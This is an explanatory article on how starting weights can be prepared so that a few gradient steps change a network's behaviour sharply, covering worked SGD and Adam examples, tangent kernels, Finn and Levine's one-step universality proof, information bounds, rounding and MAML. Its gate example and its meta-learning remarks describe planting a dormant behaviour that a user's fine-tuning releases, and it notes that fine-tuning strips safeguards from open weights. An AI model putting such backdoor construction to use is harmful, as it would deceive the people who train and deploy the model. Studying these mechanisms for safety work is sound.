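# Neural network weights prepared so that a few training steps change behaviour sharply

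## What is a gradient step, and in what sense is it small?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights through a series of small changes, called gradient steps, and a large model goes through a great many of them before anyone uses it. Although each step moves the weights only slightly, a small change in the weights can sometimes change the model's behaviour sharply.

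Prepared weights cast doubt on the assumption that a small update changes a model's behaviour only slightly. They are starting weights that a designer, or earlier training, has arranged so that a small later update has a large or chosen effect. Researchers have built them to help a model learn a new task from a few examples, to plant a behaviour that appears only after a user trains the model further, and to make a model's safeguards harder to strip out through training.

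### Weights, loss and slope

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes, and a weight as the strength of one connection. An input such as a sentence enters the first layer as numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, combines the results and passes them on, and the last layer gives the output. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, also called parameters.

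To improve the weights, training uses the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A language model learning to predict text has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up by a tiny amount. Moving every weight against its entry therefore lowers the loss, at least for a short distance. The learning rate, a number that the developer picks, sets how far to go:

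new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Calculating the gradient over all the training data for every step would take too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random sample of the data, called a batch, and draws a new batch for each step.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, and its output is its input multiplied by *w*. The weight starts at 2. The training example has an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9, so the ideal weight is 3. The model outputs 2 × 3 = 6, which is too low by 3. The loss is the squared error, 3² = 9.

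The gradient of that loss is 2 × (output − answer) × input, or 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18. This is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18. The output rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05.

Multiplying the starting slope of 18 by the distance of 0.18 gives a predicted drop in loss of 3.24. The actual drop was 2.95, because the slope flattens as the weight nears 3. A gradient is exact only at the point where it is calculated. With a learning rate of 0.2, the same gradient would move the weight to 5.6, far past the ideal value, and the loss would rise to almost 61. Developers keep steps short because the starting slope predicts the change in loss less accurately as steps get longer.

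In plain SGD, a steep slope still produces a long step. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, which largely removes this dependence. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels. Each weight moves by roughly the step size at most, and Kingma and Ba suggest a default step size of 0.001. They compare this limit to a trust region around the current weights, beyond which the gradient does not provide enough information. A weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step can exceed the limit, and with the default settings its first movement can be about three times the step size.

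On Adam's first step, the two averages cancel, so the weight in the example moves by 0.001 even though its gradient is 18.

| Update | Weight change | New weight | New output | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 0.18 | 2.18 | 6.54 | 6.05 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 60.84 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.001 | 6.003 | 8.98 |

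Adam remains in wide use, as *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) notes, and so does its close variant AdamW. A step with optimisers of this family is small in a fairly definite sense, because no single weight moves far. But the limit applies to each weight separately, and in a large model billions of weights move at once.

### Who takes the steps

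Developers train a large model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model goes through billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical images or polite answers to customers, and it uses the same kind of gradient step.

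Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs fewer computing resources, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. One weight matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If the thin matrices are four numbers wide (a "rank" of 4), they hold only 98,304 numbers between them. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the addition is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

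Training far fewer numbers reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million numbers to adapt GPT-3 to turning plain-language questions into database queries, and it reached 73.4% accuracy. Full fine-tuning of all 175 billion reached 73.8%, a difference within the noise of the test.

Different people may pretrain and fine-tune a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced of these are only several months behind the best proprietary models. Bengio and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and a user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Open release thus lets someone else, often a stranger to the developer, take the later training steps without knowing how the developer arrived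 at the starting weights.

### Three measures of an update

Whether a step is small depends on what one measures, and three quantities need separate names.

*Weight change* is the distance that the weights move. In the hand-worked SGD update it was 0.18. For many weights, the usual measure is the square root of the sum of the squared movements, which can be compared with the same measure of the weights themselves. For one matrix in the middle of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report 61.95 for the original weights and 6.91 for the rank-4 addition. The whole fine-tuning run, which took many steps, therefore changed the matrix by about 11% of its size.

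*Behaviour change* is how much the model's outputs change on a specified set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a model might answer a million ordinary questions as before and one question completely differently, and the average change over all of them would be close to zero.

*Added information* is how much information the weights hold after the step that they did not hold before. It is the hardest of the three to define precisely. One way to measure it is by the length of the message that someone with the old weights would need to reconstruct the new ones. For a step of plain SGD, the message can be short, because anyone with the old weights and the training program can recompute the step from the batch of examples and the learning rate. In the one-weight model, the message is the three numbers 3, 9 and 0.01.

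In that toy model, behaviour changes in proportion to the weight, so raising the weight by 9% raises every output by 9%. In ordinary software, the size of a change can be very different from the size of its effect on behaviour.

In November 2003 someone slipped two lines into a copy of the Linux source code. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) describes how the lines resembled a routine error check that tested whether a program had called a certain function with an odd pair of options while running as user number zero. In the C programming language, two equals signs compare a pair of values and one equals sign assigns a value. Larry McVoy pointed out on the developers' mailing list that the inserted code had only one (quoted in Ladd, 2003), so it set the user number to zero instead of checking it. On Linux, user zero is "root", the account with permission to do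 anything. The Linux team noticed the lines before they did any damage.

The line differs by one character from the harmless check it imitated. It completely changes what happens when a program makes the odd call, and has no effect on any other program. The change adds very little information, only a position in a file and a missing equals sign, because the code that gives root its powers was already part of Linux.

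Such an arrangement can also arise by accident. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the trading firm Knight Capital had left an obsolete function in its order-routing software. In late July 2012 the firm deployed new code incorrectly in the same router, and certain orders began to trigger the old function. On the morning of 1 August the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

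The comparison with neural networks has a weak point. A programmer can look for the one character that matters and change only that, whereas a gradient step changes a great many weights slightly, in a direction determined by the slope of the loss on the current batch.

### The intuition and its rival

A gradient step is short, and its direction depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, for the current examples. The gradient carries no information about a very different model further away, however low that model's loss might be. This supports a common and reasonable intuition that a large change in behaviour should build up over many steps and leave traces along the way, so a large hidden change cannot arrive all at once. Carlsmith (2023) draws on this intuition in *Scheming AIs*, where he notes that SGD cannot "hop" to a distant goal and has to approach it through tiny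 changes that each improve the model's score.

If the intuition holds, anyone who oversees training could catch most large changes while they were still forming just by testing the model at regular intervals. A user who fine-tuned a model for only a few steps on harmless data could also expect to end up with much the same model.

The rival claim is that a small step limits only how much training can add to what the weights already contain. Weights can hold latent structure, meaning encoded features, knowledge or behaviour that the model's present outputs do not show. A step that brings this structure into use might add very little information and still change the outputs a great deal. Someone could arrange for this on purpose. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) trained starting weights so that small changes to them would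 greatly improve performance on new tasks.

The GPT-3 matrix mentioned above illustrates what "already contain" could mean in practice. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the original matrix acted along the directions that fine-tuning had changed. It acted only weakly there, at 0.32 out of a total of 61.95, though well above the 0.02 they found for random directions. The fine-tuned addition had a size of 6.91 along the same directions, about 21.5 times as much. They suggest that fine-tuning may have amplified features that the model had learned in pretraining but hardly used. The figures come from one layer of one model at the end of a training run, so they don't show how quickly the amplification happened. Hu and colleagues also did not expect such a small addition to work for every task. They thought that retraining the whole model could well work better if the new task were in a different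 language from the one used in pretraining.

Both sides can accept that a step adds little information, but they disagree about its effect on behaviour. On the first view, a small change to the weights makes only a small change to behaviour, at least roughly and for any model one is likely to meet. On the second, nobody can say how much a small step will change a model's behaviour without knowing its starting weights.

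## How much can one small step change what a network does?

Two networks with different weights can give the same output on every input and still respond very differently to the same training example.

### The first-order estimate

A network's output on an input *x* has a gradient of its own, which gives the slope of the output, instead of the loss, for each weight. To estimate how a step changes the output, multiply each entry by the distance its weight moves, then add up the results. This operation on two lists is the dot product. In plain SGD, the weights move by minus the learning rate times the loss gradient, which gives

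change in output on *x* ≈ − learning rate × (output gradient on *x* · loss gradient)

If the step uses a single training example, the loss gradient is itself a product. It equals the error signal (the slope of the loss with respect to the output) times the output gradient on the training input. The estimate then becomes

change in output on *x* ≈ − learning rate × error signal × (output gradient on *x* · output gradient on the training input)

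The last factor, which *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) calls the empirical tangent kernel, measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The starting weights determine this kernel and therefore the gain, which is how much the output changes for a given error and learning rate. The training example and the current output determine the error signal.

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, and output *a* × *b* × *x* shows how much the gain can vary. It behaves identically with *a* = *b* = 1 and with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 100, because the product of the weights is 1 in both cases. Suppose each version is trained for one step on the input 1 with a target of 1.1, a learning rate of 0.0001 and half the squared error as the loss. The kernel is *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the balanced version and about 10,000 for the lopsided one. The step raises the balanced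 network's output from 1 to 1.00002 and the lopsided network's output from 1 to the target of 1.1.

The lopsided network changes more for two reasons. Its loss is steeper, so the step moves its weights about 70 times as far, and each unit of movement has about 70 times the effect. Testing the outputs before the step could not have told the two networks apart.

The kernel also determines which other outputs change, and these may not be the ones a person would expect. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, compared the gradients for statements of fact and for their negations in three language models. The two gradients pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. A typical small update that raises a model's score for a fact will therefore often raise its score for the negation too, when it ought to lower it.

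### When the estimate holds

After one step of plain SGD, the new weights are a linear function of the learning rate, but the new output usually is not. In the two-weight network, the estimate leaves out (learning rate)² × (error)² × *a* × *b*, which is negligible here, at about one ten-billionth.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyses a simplified linear network with a leftover term of the same kind. It proves that the first-order estimate fails for pretraining, where the error signal is large, and holds for fine-tuning, where it assumes the error signal is small. Measurements on language models are consistent with this result. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared a first-order score with the exact one-step change in a loss at a series of checkpoints and found a squared correlation of about 1.

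The estimate is therefore a good guide for ordinary fine-tuning. But the evidence comes from networks that nobody had designed to make it fail, and a network's behaviour can change sharply with its weights in ways that the gradient at the starting point doesn't reveal.

### Short for each weight, long for all of them

The size of a step depends on whether it is measured for each weight or for all the weights together. Suppose Adam takes its first step on a model with a billion weights, with a step size of 0.00005. Each weight moves by about 0.00005, but all the weights together move a Euclidean distance of 0.00005 times the square root of a billion, or about 1.6.

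The combined effect of those tiny movements depends on their directions. Suppose the output on some input has a slope of 0.0001 with respect to every weight. If all billion weights move in the direction that raises the output, it rises by 5, more than 30,000 times the typical change from a step of the same length in which each weight moves up or down at random. In the random step, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.00016.

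In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured this difference in published language models. His measure, "leverage", is the effect of a small update on the model's next-word probabilities, divided by the effect of random updates of the same length from the same starting weights. A leverage of 1 means that the update does no more than a random one. Because the measured effect grows with the square of the change in the model's scores, a leverage of 100 means that the scores change about 10 times as much as under a random update.

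| Training stage | Movement as a share of the weights' size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It moves the weights hundreds of times less than supervised fine-tuning does, but in directions that affect behaviour far more. This comparison covers whole training stages of many steps, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single step, though it does show that the distance between two sets of weights poorly predicts how differently the networks behave.

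In these models, the direction of the update seems to have mattered more than the starting point. A plain DPO recipe had roughly the same leverage on two small models from different developers. Switching to the recipe one of the developers had used raised the leverage five- or sixfold from the same starting weights. But nobody had prepared these models to respond strongly to a step, so the comparison doesn't show the most a designer could achieve.

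### A gate that one step opens

A designer can make the starting point matter a great deal. Consider a network that takes a single number *x* and has this output:

output = *g* × *x* + 1,000 × max(0, *g*) × *h*(*x*)

Here *g* is one weight, and max(0, *g*) equals *g* when *g* is positive and 0 otherwise. The function *h* is a behaviour already stored in other weights. It is zero on every input in the user's data but nonzero on some others. For example, *h* might be 7 when *x* is 5.

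The weight *g* starts at −0.001. Because it is negative, the gate is shut and *h* does not affect any output. The network makes a benign prediction, *g* × *x*.

A user now trains the network for one step on the input 1 with a target of 0.019. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is −0.001, which is too low by 0.02, so the gradient with respect to *g* is −0.02. The step raises *g* by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, to 0.001. The multiplier on *h* goes from 0 to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the stored behaviour appears at full strength.

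| Network | Output at *x* = 1, before → after | Output at *x* = 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| With *h* stored | −0.001 → 0.001 | −0.005 → 7.005 |
| Without *h* | −0.001 → 0.001 | −0.005 → 0.005 |

The training example, the gradient and the movement of *g* are the same in both rows, but the step releases *h* only if someone had stored it. A user who checks the network only on inputs like the training data sees the same slight improvement either way.

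The first-order estimate misses the release completely. The gate is flat at the starting point, so the slope of the output at *x* = 5 is 5, and the estimate predicts a rise of 0.01. The actual rise is 7.01. The estimate would work on the open side of the gate, where it would show a very large gain, but the designer has put the starting point just on the shut side, where the gradient does not depend on *h*.

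Such a gate needs only ordinary components. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a ReLU receives a non-negative *h*(*x*) through the weight *g*, it outputs max(0, *g*) × *h*(*x*). Three more layers, each multiplying by 10, supply the factor of 1,000.

A shut ReLU passes no gradient back, so the stored behaviour can't supply the gradient that opens its gate. The gradient on *g* has to come from the benign prediction, which is why the design uses the same weight for the gate and the benign prediction. The weights behind *h* also get no gradient from the loss while the gate is shut, so training doesn't change them.

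The designer has to anticipate the user's data at least roughly, because with a target below 0.009, one step would have left *g* negative and the gate shut. Repeated training on the original example would push *g* towards 0.019 and multiply *h* by 19, so a designer who wanted a stable release would need to cap the gate. But the designer doesn't need to control the training step, unlike a programmer who plants a backdoor by picking which character to change. The designer instead picks in advance which weight the user's data will push.

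### One step can imitate any learning procedure

The gate releases only one fixed behaviour. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that one step can do far more from suitable starting weights. They wanted to know whether model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains only a network's starting weights and then relies on ordinary gradient descent, is less powerful in principle than a network that takes a whole dataset as input.

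Finn and Levine showed that a sufficiently deep ReLU network can be given starting weights from which one gradient step on a single example makes it approximate any chosen continuous rule. The rule turns the example's input *x*, its label *y* and a test input *x*\* into an answer, and the network's output after the step can come as close to that answer as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. The rule might be a sensible way to learn, such as giving *x*\* the label *y* if the two inputs are alike, or it might have nothing to do with learning from the example. Finn and Levine point out that their construction can produce any chosen result even when the gradient points in the wrong direction.

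A single step on one training example can change a layer's weight matrix only by an update of rank 1, like a LoRA addition whose thin matrices are one number wide. This is because the matrix's gradient is the outer product of two lists, the activations from the layer before and the error signal from the layer after. Each entry of the gradient is one number from the first list times one from the second. The update therefore changes the layer's output by a multiple of one fixed list, whatever the input.

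**Why depth helps.** Several matrices in a row can get round this limit. Suppose a step changes *W*₁ by *D*₁ and *W*₂ by *D*₂, each of rank 1. The product of the two matrices becomes

(*W*₁ + *D*₁)(*W*₂ + *D*₂) = *W*₁*W*₂ + *D*₁*W*₂ + *W*₁*D*₂ + *D*₁*D*₂

The terms *D*₁*W*₂ and *W*₁*D*₂ each have rank 1, so together they can give a change of rank 2. With *N* matrices, the change can have rank *N*. Finn and Levine ignore the last term because it contains the square of the learning rate. The ReLUs don't affect this result because the construction keeps the numbers in these layers non-negative, and ReLUs leave such numbers unchanged.

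**How the information travels.** The network in the proof has a feature extractor at the input, a stack of *N* linear layers in the middle and a readout at the output. Each of the linear layers keeps three channels apart:

- The input channel carries features of whatever input the network receives.
- The message channel carries only zeros before the step.
- The flag is a single number, which also starts at zero.

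During the training step, the features of *x* travel forward along the input channel, and the readout outputs 0 for any input. Finn and Levine choose the readout's weights so that the error signal carries the label *y* back along the message channel and the flag, but nothing back along the input channel.

The update to each layer multiplies this error signal by the features of *x*. It therefore creates a new connection from the input channel to the message channel, and the connection depends on both *x* and *y*. The features of the test input *x*\* then pass through this connection and produce a message that depends on *x*, *y* and *x*\*.

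The readout also contains a switch. As long as the message is zero, the output comes from the original readout. When the message is nonzero, a second network, dormant until then, turns it into the answer. By an older theorem, a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, so the dormant network can hold whatever rule the designer wants. It has the same role as *h* in the gate example, and its weights contain the rule before the user takes any step.

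The message has to identify both inputs. Finn and Levine divide the possible inputs into bins and assign one layer to each pair of bins, one for *x* and one for *x*\*. That layer responds only when both inputs fall into its bins, and copies *y* into a slot reserved for that pair. The inputs can then be read from the position of the filled slot, and the label from its contents. The flag becomes nonzero at the training step and changes how the feature extractor represents its input. Without the flag, the network would treat *x* and *x*\* symmetrically and could not represent rules in which they play different roles.

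With more than one training example, the step follows the average of their gradients, so their messages add up. For categorical labels, the combined message is a count of how often each pair of input and label occurred. This count preserves everything about the dataset except the order of the examples, so the network can reproduce any rule that ignores order. For continuous labels, the proof also needs every training input to be different, because the labels of identical inputs would merge into one sum.

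**Conditions on the loss.** The label reaches the weights only through the gradient, so the label must be recoverable from the gradient. Half the squared error works because its gradient is minus the label when the prediction is 0. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models and classifiers, also works, since its gradient is a constant minus the label. The absolute error fails because its gradient depends only on whether the prediction was too high or too low. With a prediction of 0, labels of 2 and 9 would produce the same step. The hinge loss, which some classifiers use, fails for a similar reason.

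### What an existence proof leaves open

The construction is far from practical. Finn and Levine call their proof "simple, though inefficient". With 100 bins, it needs about 10,000 layers. If each input were a list of ten numbers with ten possible levels each, there would be 10 billion bins and 10^20 pairings.

The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find such weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) stresses the gap between what a network can represent and what gradient descent can reach. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units and data produced by such a network, so a method that is efficient in every case is very unlikely to exist. Writing the weights by hand, as in the gate example, avoids this obstacle.

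Finn and Levine tested whether depth helps in trained networks. Each network had to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points in one gradient step. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five while keeping the total at about 40,000 weights. Deeper networks did better. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients directly, and so had nothing to learn from the points, gained nothing from a second hidden layer. This supports the idea that depth makes a single step more expressive, though the task was small and simple.

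Numerical precision is a further difficulty. The message in the proof is proportional to the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.000001, the dormant network must read differences of about one part in a million, and the switch must distinguish a message that small from zero. Rounding errors could easily be larger than the message.

Abbe and colleagues showed how numerical precision limits what stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn in general, given many steps and a model built for the purpose. In a batch of *b* examples, each example contributes only 1/*b* of the average gradient. If the computer rounds gradients to multiples of a number smaller than 1/(8*b*) (0.000125 for a batch of 1,000), SGD can imitate any method that learns from individual examples. With much coarser rounding or much larger batches, it can do no more than methods that use only approximate averages over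 the data, which are strictly weaker.

### How much information a step can add

The theorem allows a step to change behaviour in almost any way, but a short argument puts a firm limit on how much information the step can add.

Fix the update rule, including the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate. As in the one-weight model, anyone who has the old weights can then recompute the new ones from the batch. Write *K*(*A* | *B*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *A* from *B*, and *K*(*A*) for the length when there is nothing to start from. Then

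*K*(new weights | old weights) ≤ *K*(batch) + constant

The constant covers the update program and does not depend on the weights or the batch. If the optimiser is Adam, its running averages count as part of the old weights. Any random numbers the update uses count as part of the batch.

A batch of a million characters holds at most 8 million bits at one byte per character, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits. A training step on this batch can change every weight, but apart from the constant it adds information equal to at most 0.05% of the model's size. The same limit applies to data traps, which are weights built so that one step copies a training example into them.

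The inequality limits the number of possible outcomes, but not how much each one changes the network's behaviour. From given starting weights, a batch with *n* possible forms can lead to at most *n* different sets of new weights. If the user's only free choice is a yes-or-no label, there are two possible results, but either could activate a large stored behaviour. In the gate example, the batch consists of the numbers 1 and 0.019, while *h* can be as complicated as the designer likes.

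### Where the step size comes in

The learning rate enters the inequality only through the fixed update rule. In exact arithmetic, a tiny step can carry as much information as a large one, because anyone who knows the learning rate can divide the change in the weights by it to recover the gradient.

Noise changes this. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, studied training in which each step also adds random noise to the weights. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* on each of *d* weights, and the gradient's length never exceeds *L*, the information that one step takes from the data is at most

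(*d*/2) × log(1 + learning rate² × *L*² / (*d* × *σ*²))

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. For a billion weights, a step as long as the typical noise could carry up to 500 million bits, while one a hundredth as long could carry at most about 72,000. Pensia and colleagues note that the result does not apply to plain SGD, which adds no separate noise.

Plain SGD still involves rounding, because computers store each weight with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.0000000019 apart. A weight of 0.02 that moves by at most 0.00005 in either direction can therefore end on about 54,000 different values, which gives just under 16 bits of information. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding to the nearest value cancels the whole movement and the weight gains no information.

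Rounding affects large weights most, because the gaps between stored values grow with the size of the weight. When Shiromani trained a model with half a billion weights directly in bfloat16, 36–46% of them were too large for a step size of 0.00005 to move. With a step size of 0.0000005, 99% were too large. A gate weight near 0.001 could be changed by a movement hundreds of times smaller than a weight near 1 would need, so a small weight is a good choice for a gate.

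A smaller learning rate therefore weakens a step in two ways, because each weight change is smaller and more of the changes are lost to rounding. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that the share of a step's effect that survives rounding grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate, until it levels off. Below that point, halving the learning rate cuts the estimated drop in loss to about a quarter. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average, removes the extra weakening caused by rounding.

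Many developers keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights to accumulate small updates, and run the model from a rounded 16-bit copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, compared a 32-bit model with a rounded one on 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. One step with a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the 32-bit model's score from 17% to 84%. The rounded model stayed at 19% through three steps. The test was small, but it shows that one short step can sharply change an ordinary model's behaviour, and that rounding can hide the change.

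The copies can also diverge over a longer run. Gao and Gao found that after 99 steps of training on programming problems, the rounded copy scored 59.8% on a coding test and the master copy scored 9.1%. Rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%, which normally makes little difference to a model's output. But here training had shifted many weights in consistent directions by amounts that rounding removed, so the effects of those small shifts added up instead of cancelling.

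## How does meta-learning prepare weights to change quickly?

Finn and Levine's theorem shows that starting weights exist from which one training step can produce almost any behaviour, but a designer still has to find them. Meta-learning is a way to search for them by training. Each round simulates the later training, measures how well the resulting network performs, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next simulated run produces a better-performing network.

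*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) cites work on this idea from as early as 1987. According to the survey, meta-learning differs from ordinary pretraining because it optimizes weights for performance after further learning, averaged over many tasks, rather than for performance on the training data. The best-known version, Finn and colleagues' Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), works with any model that learns by gradient descent.

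### Two loops

MAML needs a family of related tasks, such as fitting different curves or telling apart different sets of five objects. Each task comes with some examples to learn from and others to test on. One round of training has four stages:

1. Draw a small batch of tasks.
2. For each task, copy the starting weights and take one or a few gradient steps on the learning examples. This is the inner loop.
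3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on the test examples for its task, and add up the losses.
4. Take one gradient step on the starting weights to lower that total, and discard the copies. This is the outer loop.

With a single inner step, MAML looks for the starting weights that minimise

sum over tasks of: test loss at (starting weights − inner learning rate × gradient on the learning examples)

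This formula does not include the loss at the starting weights, so a network can be useless before the inner step and still minimise MAML's objective.

The two-weight network, with output *a* × *b* × *x*, shows how meta-learning differs from pretraining. Suppose one task is to multiply the input by 1.1 and another is to multiply it by 0.9. The balanced and lopsided versions give the same outputs, so each has an average loss of 0.005 on an input of 1, and pretraining favours neither. One step with the earlier learning rate of 0.0001 barely changes the balanced network's loss but cuts the lopsided network's loss practically to zero on whichever task it is trained on, so MAML's objective strongly favours the lopsided network.

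Finn and colleagues describe MAML in similar terms, as maximising the sensitivity of new tasks' losses to the weights, which makes the network easy to change. But they also describe it as building internal features that suit many tasks, so that the network needs only a slight adjustment, perhaps mostly to the last layer.

### A gradient through a gradient

The outer step requires the slope of the final loss with respect to the starting weights, even though the inner loop changes the weights before that loss is computed. The calculation is easy to follow in the one-weight model.

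The task is to triple the input. The inner step is the earlier SGD update, which used a learning rate of 0.01 and moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. The test example has input 1 and answer 3. The adapted model outputs 2.18, which is 0.82 too low, so the slope of the test loss at the adapted weight is 2 × (−0.82) × 1 = −1.64.

That is the slope at 2.18, and the outer loop adjusts the 2. Raising the starting weight slightly doesn't raise the adapted weight by the same amount, because a better start has a smaller error and so takes a shorter step. Working through the update gives

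adapted weight = 0.82 × starting weight + 0.54

The outer gradient is therefore 0.82 × (−1.64), or about −1.34.

The factor of 0.82 is 1 minus the learning rate times the second derivative of the learning loss, and that second derivative is 18 here. For a network with many weights, the second derivatives form a table, called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. A billion weights would give 10^18 entries. Software can multiply a list of numbers by this table without writing the table out, but this takes an extra backward pass through the network. An inner loop of several steps has one such factor for each step, so the calculation has to run back through all of the simulated training.

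### Sine waves, photographs and a running robot

Finn and colleagues first tried MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height, from 0.1 to 5, and its own horizontal shift. The network had 1,761 weights, with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. The inner loop took one step on 10 points with a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on all the waves in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with a learning rate tuned for the purpose. They also trained 500 networks on one wave each and averaged their weights.

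These are the mean squared errors when the networks had only five points to learn from:

| Starting weights | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Average of 500 networks (best version) | 2.91 | 2.72 | 2.71 |

Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the MAML network could predict the wave in the other half. It had evidently stored the general shape of a sine wave and needed the points only to set the height and shift. Ordinary pretraining was a weak baseline on this problem because different waves give different answers for the same input, so a network trained to fit them all at once learns something close to their average.

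A harder test used MiniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. In the "5-way 1-shot" version, the network gets one labelled photograph from each of five classes that were not in its training data, then sorts new photographs into those classes. Guessing would score 20%. MAML scored 48.70%, against 28.86% for fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network. With five photographs per class, MAML scored 63.11% and fine-tuning 49.79%. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline, since a simple nearest-neighbour comparison scored 41.08% in the 1-shot version.

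For the MiniImageNet scores, the inner loop took five steps in training and ten at test time, each with a learning rate of 0.01. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, retrained MAML with these settings and recorded the accuracy after every step. With five photographs per class, accuracy was 20.02% after the first step and 20.15% after the second, no better than guessing, but 60.31% after the third. The outer loop scores only the weights at the end of the inner loop, so it does nothing to make the improvement gradual.

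In a third experiment, one step was enough for a simulated two-legged robot to learn whether to run forwards or backwards. Its average score was −51 before the inner loop. That step, based on 20 trial runs, raised the score to 293, and two more steps added only about 22 points.

### Leaving out the second derivatives

Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order approximation, which needs less computation because it ignores how the inner steps depend on the starting weights. In the one-weight example, it replaces the factor of 0.82 with 1, so the outer gradient is −1.64 instead of −1.34. The simulated training still matters because the method computes the gradient at the adapted weights, not the starting ones.

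On MiniImageNet, the shortcut barely changed accuracy. With one photograph per class it scored 48.07%, compared with 48.70% for full MAML, and with five it scored 63.15%, compared with 63.11%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The shortcut also sped up the network's computation by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks are nearly linear over short distances, so most of the second derivatives that the shortcut omits are close to zero.

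In the two-weight network, the shortcut can also make the weights more sensitive. If *a* and *b* start slightly unequal, the full outer gradient pushes them further apart while their product stays near 1, which raises the gain. For small learning rates, the first-order gradient pushes in the same direction about half as hard. It does so because the inner step moves *a* and *b* slightly on each task, so the two tasks' gradients no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder pushes towards steeper weights.

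For large models the saving is much greater than a third. The full calculation must store or recompute every step of the simulated fine-tuning, and a realistic simulation may have many steps. The first-order version needs only an ordinary gradient at the end, which standard training software already provides, so anyone with the resources to fine-tune a large model many times can also meta-train it. This is true whether the aim is to improve a model's learning or to plant a behaviour that a user's fine-tuning will switch on.

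*Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) describes Reptile, a related shortcut that simplifies MAML further. Reptile trains a copy of the model on one task, then moves the starting weights partway towards the copy's trained weights. The first evidence that such shortcuts lose little performance came from a small image network with four convolutional layers, and it may not hold for every task or model.

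### What the inner steps change

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) investigated whether MAML succeeded on MiniImageNet because its weights were easy to change or because its features didn't need to change. Finn and colleagues had described both possibilities.

They divided the network into its last layer, the head, and everything before it, the body. The head has to change in any such test because the classes are numbered arbitrarily, so the first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. It was unclear whether the body changes too.

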